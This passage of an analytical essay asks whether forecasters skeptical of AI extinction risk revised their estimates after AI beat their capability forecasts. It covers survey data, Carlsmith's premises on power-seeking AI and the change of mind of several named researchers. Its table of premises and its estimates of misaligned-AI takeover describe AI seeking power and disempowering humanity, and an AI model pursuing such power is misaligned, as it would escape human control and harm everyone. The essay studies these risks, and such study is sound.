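which is what the superforecasters gave. An expert who gives the fast view 47% will forecast about 25%, as the experts did. The ratio between the two people is 3.5, but the Bayes factor between the two views is 50 / 2.5 = 20. After seeing the result, the superforecaster should raise the fast view from 10% to about 69%.

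I chose those percentages to fit, and others fit as well.

Both forecasts could also have come from two views that gave the result probabilities of 30% and 5%, and the Bayes factor between those views would be only 6. We can't tell from the groups' forecasts which pair of views people had in mind. To find out, we would need superforecasters to give separate forecasts for whether scaling kept working or didn't.

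The experts also expected too little progress. Someone who had given each of the four results a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by a factor of about 31, under the same independence assumption used to get 65. Anyone revising their expectations in light of the results should therefore consider going beyond the experts' forecasts, not just matching them.

A smaller problem has the opposite effect, making the evidence look stronger than it was. The institute's percentages seem to be the chances of a result at least as good as the one that occurred, such as Olympiad gold in 2025 or earlier, but a strict Bayes factor would use the chance of the actual result. Including even better results has this effect because they would normally have favored the experts more.

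### Does being right about progress mean being right about risk?

A quicker way to use the benchmark results is to give more weight to the group that forecast them better. An outsider who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would have averaged the extinction estimates of 0.38% and, from the experts, 3% to get 1.69%. Weighting the experts 2.8 to 1 would raise that average to 2.3%, and weighting them 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 3%.

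This shortcut assumes that people who forecast AI progress well also judge its dangers well. The Forecasting Research Institute raised the same issue about its skeptics and concerned participants, asking whether, and how much, we should trust one side's estimate for 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030. It left the question open.

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted tournament participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and each risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the others.

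That undercuts the argument, which skeptics might make, that we should believe low estimates because the best forecasters give them. It equally undercuts the claim that the accurate forecasters were the worried ones. But it provides little evidence about AI in particular, because most of the 38 questions were about other topics, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

A calculation shows how easily those other questions could hide a real pattern. Suppose accuracy on the four AI questions had a correlation of 0.4 with people's risk estimates, and accuracy on the other 34 had none. If the 38 scores were independent and varied equally, the correlation for overall accuracy would be

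0.4 × √(4/38) ≈ 0.13.

With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the institute could easily have missed this one. If people's scores on the four AI questions rose and fell together completely, the overall correlation would be about 0.23, which the institute would probably have detected. The null result is thus some evidence against a strong link between AI accuracy and risk estimates, but it can't rule out a moderate one. (The 38 also included some other indicators of AI progress, which would make a link easier to detect, but participants didn't all answer every question, which would make it harder.)

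Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have done relatively well on MATH and badly on hydrogen prices. If such people tend to worry more about AI, their good AI forecasts and bad climate forecasts would offset each other in the overall score.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. This is another reason why short-run results separate the two camps poorly. If forecasts are similar for 2024 and very different for 2100, the events of 2024 can't do much to settle the disagreement. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when the risk of being proved wrong is remote. That would help explain the high estimates, but it could apply equally to the skeptics, whose forecasts for 2100 were just as remote from being tested.

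### Looking at AI questions alone

A better test would score each participant on the AI questions only and compare those scores with their extinction estimates, ideally within each group. Across the whole tournament, the AI experts were both more worried and more accurate about AI, but their greater knowledge of AI could alone explain their accuracy. The case for trusting worried people's judgment would be stronger if the superforecasters who came closest on MATH and the Olympiad had also given higher extinction estimates than other superforecasters. No such analysis of the tournament seems to have been published.

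The nearest substitute comes from AI Digest's survey for 2025, in which Epoch AI found a small advantage for respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030. That advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and the comparison groups people by when they expected advanced AI, not by how dangerous they thought it would be. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) did divide the benchmark forecasts by respondents' views on risk, but it did so in May 2025, before the results were in, so it shows what each group expected and not which was more accurate. The sample would also make a poor test of skeptics, since three-quarters of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%.

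The same survey gives some idea of how well skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting danger. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

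It is no great failure when an event given a 30% chance happens, but the reasoning behind the forecasts was partly wrong. Many respondents doubted that models would give people without expert training meaningful help in creating such a threat, but Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have reached that level. The respondents were mostly worried about AI, and their median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the result, yet they underestimated how soon a specific danger would appear. They also overestimated how much the public would react, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the actual share.

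## Whether the risk estimates moved

A superforecaster from 2022 who adopted the AGI dates forecast in 2026, and changed nothing else, would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.225% to about 0.64%. To find out whether real superforecasters made a similar revision, we would need a matched panel, in which the same people answer the same question at two dates. The only published matched panel of skeptics on AI risk seems to be a group of 11 people over about two months in 2023. Every other estimate since the tournament comes from different people, and usually from a different question.

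### Nobody went back to the 2022 participants

No follow-up survey of the tournament's participants appears to have been published, though in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-range forecasts they had made in 2022.

Surveying the same participants again would be very useful even if half of them ignored the invitation. The institute has each person's original forecast, so it could compare each new answer with the same person's earlier one. People willing to answer twice may not be typical, but that is a smaller problem than comparing forecasts from different people.

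The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI's expected effect on society in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Among those who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved the same way. These answers can't be used as risk estimates, because a forecaster who moves AI up to that level, which electricity also reached, may be expecting benefits such as cheap medicine.

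### Eleven skeptics in the spring of 2023

Only the adversarial collaboration has estimates from the same skeptics at two points in time. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. That is an increase of a fifth, in the direction one would expect after their capability forecasts were beaten. But the median of 11 answers is the sixth-highest, so a change in one person's answer could account for the whole increase. Nearly as many skeptics lowered their estimates as raised them.

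The timing also limits what we can learn from the comparison. The skeptics gave their first estimates in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out and a few weeks after GPT-4. Anyone alarmed by those models could have raised their estimate before the project began. The project also ended before AI reached 69.6% on MATH, and two years before it won gold at the Olympiad.

The tournament's own figure can't fill in the missing months, because the Forecasting Research Institute picked these skeptics for having tournament estimates below 1%, which guaranteed a low median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% in October 2022 and the skeptics' was 0.12% in May 2023, even though the 2023 question counted a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. That difference of two-thirds is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. The concerned group's final median, which *Results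 from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives as 20%, can't be read as a continuation of the tournament experts' 3% either, because the institute recruited that group for being worried.

### Good Judgment's superforecasters and the six premises

In the same month another group of superforecasters finished a different exercise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written a report for Open Philanthropy, his employer, that broke the case for AI catastrophe into six premises. Good Judgment, the company that runs Good Judgment Open, had some superforecasters review the report and put a probability on each premise. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, set their medians next to his own. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true:

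| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes feasible to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outdoes people at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks worth using | 40% | 58% |
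| High-impact failures: some of these systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

These superforecasters gave the first premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did, so their 1% estimate did not come from expecting slow progress. The first three premises describe a world in which people can build powerful AI, want to, and find it hard to make safe. Multiplying their probabilities gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. The last three premises give 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters therefore thought the dangerous situation was twice as likely as he did, but about fifty times less likely to end in catastrophe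 if it arose.

News about speed could therefore change their total only slightly through the first premise. Raising Timelines from 80% to 100% multiplies the product by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which would turn 1% into 1.25%. But the premise covers only whether such AI is feasible by 2070. AI that arrives in 2030 leaves less time to prepare than AI that arrives in 2065, so a forecaster who accepted the earlier date might also raise the probabilities of the later premises.

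A change in the superforecasters' values would affect their overall risk estimate more than any change to their first-premise estimate could. The sixth premise concerns how bad permanent disempowerment would be, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question for ethics. If the superforecasters had shared his 95% on that premise, the product of their probabilities would have been 2.4 times as large.

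Multiplying all six of their medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they stated. The medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the overall estimate. Listing the premises separately may also have made the product too low, because someone asked for six probabilities in a row may forget to assume the earlier premises each time, or may hesitate to give any probability close to 100%. The reviewers' questionnaire included this concern and a question about whether their direct estimate would differ. Because the estimate depends this much on how it is elicited, it can't be used to detect a revision of the same size.

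Good Judgment asked separately about AGI, and those estimates appear to have risen. The group put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% and, if it arrived by then, the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. In the survey that followed the 2022 tournament, between November and February, the superforecasters had given 13% and 3%. If the two sets of answers are treated as a series, the first estimate roughly tripled and the second doubled in a few months.

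I doubt that it is one.

The 3% and the 6% came from different people, and the 6% covers outcomes that the 3% left out, because out-of-control AGI could ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Estimates also depend heavily on how advanced AI is defined. The same group gave an 80% chance of the AI described in the first premise and a 40% chance of AGI by the same year. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are technically compatible but wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap.

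The exercise doesn't provide a before-and-after comparison of the risk estimates. The superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and more superforecasters joined. Everyone had a last chance to update in May 2023, and the published medians use each person's latest forecast.

Carlsmith moved a little toward the superforecasters' low estimates. He had not found the written reviews persuasive and was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on such distant questions. But he reasoned that if a higher estimate from them would have made him more confident, a lower one should make him somewhat less so.

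### What forecasters expected in 2026

The next estimates come from the ninth wave of LEAP, in May and June 2026. By then, AI had overtaken all four of the tournament's AI forecasts. On harm from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the superforecasters' median only for the smaller kind of event, which causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Their median probability of such an event by the end of 2050 was 70%, twice the public's 35%.

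Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Allowing for the possibility that it doesn't happen, the typical superforecaster's answers imply about a 35% chance by 2035. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

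The 2026 superforecasters expected more trouble of this kind from AI than the experts did, whereas the 2022 superforecasters had given lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction than the experts. But nobody asked the 2022 superforecasters about an event this small, and they might also have said 70%.

For AI catastrophe, the same summary gives the experts' medians and leaves out the superforecasters'. The experts' overall figures, without any assumption about the speed of progress, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). They can go next to the tournament's, because the definition is nearly the same:

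| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

I don't think either comparison of the risk estimates shows a trend from 2022 to 2026. The 2026 experts' estimate for 2100 was more than double that of the 2022 superforecasters, but less than half that of the 2022 experts. The comparison with the 2022 experts is fairer because both groups are at least experts, and taken alone it would suggest that concern declined during four years in which AI kept beating expectations.

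### Why the two rows of experts don't make a trend

The main problem with comparing the tournament and LEAP is that they recruited different kinds of experts, so the median can change a lot even if no individual changes their mind. If 16 of 30 experts say 12% and 14 say 3%, the median is 12%. Replacing three of the experts who say 12% with three who say 3% lowers the median to 3%.

The two groups of experts also answered under different conditions. The tournament's experts had months to debate. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and each survey covered many questions. More time can raise or lower an estimate.

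The wording of LEAP's question was also ambiguous. Forecasters had to decide whether a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" includes, for example, a plague that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help. Two people with identical expectations could give very different numbers if they interpreted the phrase differently.

LEAP's panelists also saw the slow and rapid scenarios. A vivid description of AI that matches the best humans at everything might raise someone's overall estimate, and a description of a modest assistant might lower it.

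The scenarios do at least allow a check on how much room the 2026 estimate has left to rise. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 after slow progress, 10% after rapid progress and 5% overall. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall figure would imply a chance of rapid progress of

(5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 37.5%.

The calculation is rough because it uses separate medians and ignores moderate progress. Still, the typical expert seems to have already allowed for rapid progress, and becoming certain of it would only double their risk estimate.

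The shortest forecast runs to the end of 2030, which was a little over eight years away in October 2022 and about four and a half in June 2026. The 2022 experts' 0.35% therefore works out at about 0.04% a year, and the 2026 experts' 0.3% at nearly 0.07%. The newer group estimated a higher risk per year to 2030, even though its total was lower. The shorter period hardly affects the forecasts for 2100, which covered 78 years in 2022 and about 75 in 2026.

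A table in the institute's full results could settle part of this by showing what LEAP's superforecasters said about catastrophe. The comparison would still be between two different groups of people, but most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title in the same government-sponsored tournaments as their predecessors, so they are a closer match than the experts are. A median of 6% for 2100 would be reason to suspect a real rise from 2.13%, while 3% would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in membership.

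Short summaries of what superforecasters think may also mislead. In February 2026 the institute wrote that superforecasters were the group most bullish about automated forecasting, with a median prediction that AI would beat superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report "tells a very different story from the summary." Good Judgment's business depends on human forecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. But its complaint also applies to the 70%, because a single median can hide both a wide spread of answers and the reasons behind them.

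The institute said its next wave would cover the benefits of AI. If it later repeats the Wave 9 questions with the same panelists, it will have the matched panel on catastrophic risk that has been missing so far, but the data will start only in 2026.

### AI researchers moved their dates and kept their 5%

Surveys of AI researchers can show whether risk estimates tend to change when capability forecasts do, because the same team asked the same question about risk before and after a large change in the dates researchers expected. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The researchers aren't skeptics as a group, since their median risk estimate is well above 1%.

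The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between those years, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. Comments on a Manifold prediction market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), add that the mean probability fell from about 14% to 9%.

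The wording of the question greatly weakens this as evidence that people's views on risk don't depend on the speed of progress. The researchers had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who moved the arrival date from 2060 to 2047 had no need to change that answer, unless they also thought an earlier arrival would be more dangerous. That assumption removes the most direct way slow progress could have kept an estimate low. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.3% by 2100 because they think AGI will probably come later could have given a much higher number to this question all along.

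A median of exactly 5% can also stay the same when many researchers change their answers, because people who want to say "small but worth worrying about" tend to pick that number. Suppose 35% of respondents answer below 5%, 30% answer exactly 5% and 35% answer above it. If 14% of all respondents then moved from the bottom group to the top one, the median would still be 5%, however large their increases.

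The mix of respondents changed too, though this seems less serious. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues found that surveying more venues had no notable effect on opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the same study, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes selection bias less likely, but it can't rule out that worried people (or enthusiastic ones) were keener to answer, which is the kind of selection Sarma and colleagues warn about.

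Estimates differed for other versions of the question. In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction.

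The choice of respondents matters even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly and two years had passed, so the gap should not be read as a tenfold rise in concern within one population. A twofold gap between two groups needs the same caution, even when it fits a particular explanation.

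AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and released it in 2026. Todd cites the survey's forecast about mathematics but doesn't discuss its risk estimates. Traders in the small Manifold market had given a 69% chance that the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes would rise above 5%. The researchers answered the survey before the Olympiad gold medals and all of AI's 2026 results in mathematics, so it can't show how they reacted to those results.

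### Good forecasters with high estimates

Some skilled forecasters disagree with the low estimates in the series so far. Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose predictions for MATH had been far too low in 2021, published estimates of AI risk in 2022. Thirteen of its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe.

Samotsvety reported that most of its members had strong records on Good Judgment Open and that a few were also superforecasters. It acknowledged leaning somewhat toward effective altruism because some people had joined through social connections. Most members had at least read Carlsmith's report.

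Samotsvety's members underestimated AI progress about as badly as anyone, yet they considered the risk high, so underestimating progress on MATH didn't always go with a low estimate of risk. They also gave AGI by 2100 about a three-in-four chance, much as the tournament's superforecasters did on the question about Nick Bostrom. Despite these similar expectations, the two groups' estimates of disaster differed by more than a factor of ten. They were estimating different outcomes, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but the superforecasters put even AI catastrophe at only 2.13%.

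The tournament's superforecasters also disagreed with one another. In the first stage, their median estimate for extinction by 2030 was a tiny fraction of 1%, but at least one gave 21.9%. Others gave exactly zero, a strange answer from people with a record of forecasting in probabilities, because no evidence could ever change it. Across all participants, excluding seven who said zero, the middle 90% of estimates for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. A shift in the median of a group this divided is very weak evidence of how most of its members reacted.

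In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk forecasts from four leading AI models, after one model had matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. The models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their forecasts also varied, with Anthropic's Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 7.5%. The models were presumably trained on many human estimates of AI risk, so I would not count their forecasts as independent evidence. But the forecasts weaken the idea that accuracy on ordinary questions leads a forecaster to a low estimate of AI risk.

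### Direction, size and confidence

These are the main estimates in order of date. Only the two rows for the 11 skeptics compare the same people.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median or group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% |
| September 2022 | 13 Samotsvety forecasters | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
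| October 2022 | 88 tournament superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| October 2022 | 88 tournament superforecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| April 2023 | 11 skeptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.10% |
| May 2023 | The same 11 skeptics | The same | 0.12% |
| May 2023 | Good Judgment superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |
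| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Same question as in 2022 | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% |

The best guess is that skeptics' estimates stayed about the same through the spring of 2023, or perhaps rose slightly. The only measured change is from 0.10% to 0.12%. We can be fairly confident that the first surprises, up to and including GPT-4, did not move most of these skeptics anywhere near the concerned group's 20%, because they still gave very low estimates afterward.

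On the skeptics' own stated views, the missed forecasts should have roughly doubled or tripled their risk estimates, but these surveys are too imprecise to detect a change of that size. Three groups made up mostly or entirely of superforecasters gave headline figures of 0.38%, 0.12% and 1% within about seven months of each other. The highest is about eight times the lowest, and differences in question and recruitment could explain the whole gap, so the figures are compatible with either a tripling or no change.

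The evidence on skeptics is even weaker for the period after May 2023, which is when the Olympiad result, the jump in FrontierMath scores and the growth in AI companies' revenue all came. LEAP's superforecasters answered in 2026, after most of these developments. Their 70% figure shows that they expected serious accidents, but it doesn't show whether the typical superforecaster would still have put the chance of extinction below 1%.

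## What individual skeptics said before and after

Named people usually explain why they changed their minds, so we can check whether their earlier view depended on expecting slow progress. A group's median doesn't include those reasons. To compare a person's views over time, we need two dated statements about the same thing. But a statement like "I'm worried" doesn't give a probability, and hardly any of the well-known people who changed their minds had published a figure for extinction risk in 2022.

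### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but had changed his mind, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

Hinton's earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years, counted from 2022, gives a range of 2052 to 2072. That range includes 2060, the tournament superforecasters' median date for advanced AI. The milestones differ, but Hinton seems to have started with roughly the same timeline as the superforecasters, and he became alarmed when he abandoned it.

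Hinton's earlier view of AI's dangers is harder to establish. A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes an interview from before he resigned in which he largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios and praised Google's caution. But according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, when people asked him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would quote Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atom bomb, on going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". That is an odd answer from someone who sees no danger, so his earlier view may have been closer to believing the danger was distant than to believing AI was safe.

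Hinton was also concerned that digital systems may learn better than brains do. Computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned with one another almost instantly, while human speech carries about 39 bits per second. A machine that used only the principles behind human intelligence would therefore become much more intelligent than humans. This argument applies whenever such AI arrives, so someone who adopted only Hinton's new timeline would have had less reason to worry than he did.

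### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, gave the fullest account of changing his mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled in August 2023 that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away". He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he thought it would matter only in the distant future.

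That distance also supported two of Bengio's other reasons for not worrying. He had assumed that society would enjoy large benefits from AI long before it became dangerous, and that such remote technology would probably work too differently from current models for anyone to design useful safety measures yet. Both assumptions weakened when he shortened his estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

ChatGPT didn't convince Bengio immediately. He looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. He had argued in his papers that AI lacked certain ingredients for reasoning, but GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. Many skeptics in the tournament had also expected the gains from scaling to run out, so the evidence that changed his mind bore directly on one of their main arguments.

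Bengio had also realized how cheaply someone could turn a harmless model into a malicious one, or into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In the weighted average used earlier, he raised both the probability of rapid progress and the risk he attached to it.

Bengio's memory of his old estimate varies a little. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from mid-2023, he gives it as 20 to 100 years. If he already took 20 years seriously, he changed his view less than if he had been thinking in centuries. He gave both accounts after the change. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* also came afterward, but sooner. In it he cites an "unexpected acceleration" and says that a year earlier he probably wouldn't have signed the letter, which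 called for a pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4.

The *FAQ* also proposes a way to turn such views into a number. It asks readers for the probabilities of four statements, assuming no major change in regulation:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
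- **C:** If so, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** Existing defenses will protect us even if B or C happens.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that B or C (or both) happens. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts B at 30%, C at 40% and D at 80%. The bracket is then 58%, and multiplying it by the 20% chance that defenses fail gives 11.6%. If this person puts A at 2%, the total risk is 0.23%. If they raise A to 40% and change nothing else, the total risk is 4.6%, twenty times as high.

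Much of that jump comes from the ten-year window. A disaster in 2065 falls outside the window but counts in an estimate of the risk by 2100. Someone thinking about the next decade could therefore go from calm to alarmed on news that would only double or triple a superforecaster's estimate for the century. This difference in time frame may explain part of the contrast between Bengio and the tournament's superforecasters.

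We also can't infer from Bengio's alarm how likely he thought disaster was. He argued for "agnostic prudence" on the grounds that the stakes are enormous and nobody can rule the danger out. He illustrated this with a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Two people with the same estimate could therefore make opposite public statements, and one of them could switch sides without changing the estimate.

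### Douglas Hofstadter

The evidence that Hinton and Bengio were once less worried comes mostly from later recollections. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published his doubts about AI in June 2022, the month the tournament opened. He called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless" in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. When he and a colleague asked it what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it replied that they typically have toast and fruit. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to this because the world was changing faster than he had expected.

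A year later, in June 2023, Hofstadter told Kim in the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* that he had once expected AI to need hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind. The goal had seemed so remote, he said, that "I wasn't worried about it." Now part of him thought AI would eclipse humans in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He found it "certainly conceivable" that AI would destroy humanity.

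Hofstadter saw speed as part of the danger. He said it "might be okay" if humanity gave way to more intelligent successors over hundreds of years, but the prospect of that happening within a few years terrified him.

He had based his old timeline on a theory of the mind. He had thought intelligence was too complex for any computer to match soon, and he was astonished that networks whose signals travel in only one direction could produce what looked like deep thought. The success of language models therefore undermined his theory as well as his timeline. A superforecaster who had reasoned from base rates instead of a theory of the mind might find the same models much less unsettling.

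Still, the 2022 article is about consciousness, and a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. The evidence that he was once calm about the danger is again his own later recollection. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post that welcomed the interview, notes that he had been voicing similar thoughts in private since at least 2014. He had once told a room of about 20 Google engineers that AI research terrified him. In the 2023 interview, he may therefore partly have been making public what he had already said in private.

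Although Hofstadter feared what AI was becoming, he did not withdraw all his criticism of it. In the interview he mentioned ChatGPT's "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as calling it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities.

### People who changed their minds about capabilities

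The superforecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026 he wrote that they had come close. He thinks his earlier statement was probably true at the time, but he no longer accepts the reasons behind it.

He had doubted that language models could produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge, and then AI began solving important open problems in mathematics. He had also valued human judgment more highly. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system answered a question by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. (De Neufville has been working with the company that built it, so he has both a close view and an interest.)

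De Neufville's earlier view was based on the kind of system a language model is, and only indirectly on how fast such systems would improve. His essay is also about forecasting, not extinction. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had expected their risk estimates to stay very low even if AI clearly beat superforecasters, so a superforecaster could change his mind about AI's forecasting ability as completely as de Neufville did and still be skeptical about extinction.

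Many more people revised their expectations in November 2026. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton's article is about dates, so the admission in its title does not show that any of these experts had previously thought AI was safe.

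Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made a large, well-documented change to their timelines in under three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The change can't show whether low risk estimates depended on expecting slow progress, because these forecasters never had low risk estimates.

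The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). AI companies were training models separately in skills such as using Excel or a web browser, and he argued that this would be pointless if they were close to building something that learned the way people do. By November 2026, he had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, a forecast he defended in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He still thinks that weak learning holds current models back, and he rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all office work. His forecast now depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI.

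Karthik Tadepalli moved the other way within weeks. After publishing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, he pulled back from that view in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He argued that faster AI research shows AI is getting better at AI research, but not that an AI with that skill would soon master everything else, since progress in other fields may depend on data that takes time to collect. People with long timelines usually dispute this step, so he thinks METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

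Long timelines don't always go with low concern, either. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that month, had a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought the situation already called for a serious plan.

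### People who kept their view

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known AI scientist to reject the fear that AI could cause human extinction. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They wrote that humans got that drive from evolution and that AI never had to evolve. In October 2024 LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as an existential threat was nonsense. Bengio had debated him many times by July 2024. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from that month, Bengio described his friend's views on some of these issues as very different from his own.

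LeCun's argument is about AI's motives, so it doesn't depend on how soon human-level AI arrives. He can accept that scores on MATH rose much faster than people expected and still see no reason to raise his estimate of the risk. An AI that sought power without being asked to would count against his argument. The 2023 skeptics also said that such evidence would do the most to change their minds.

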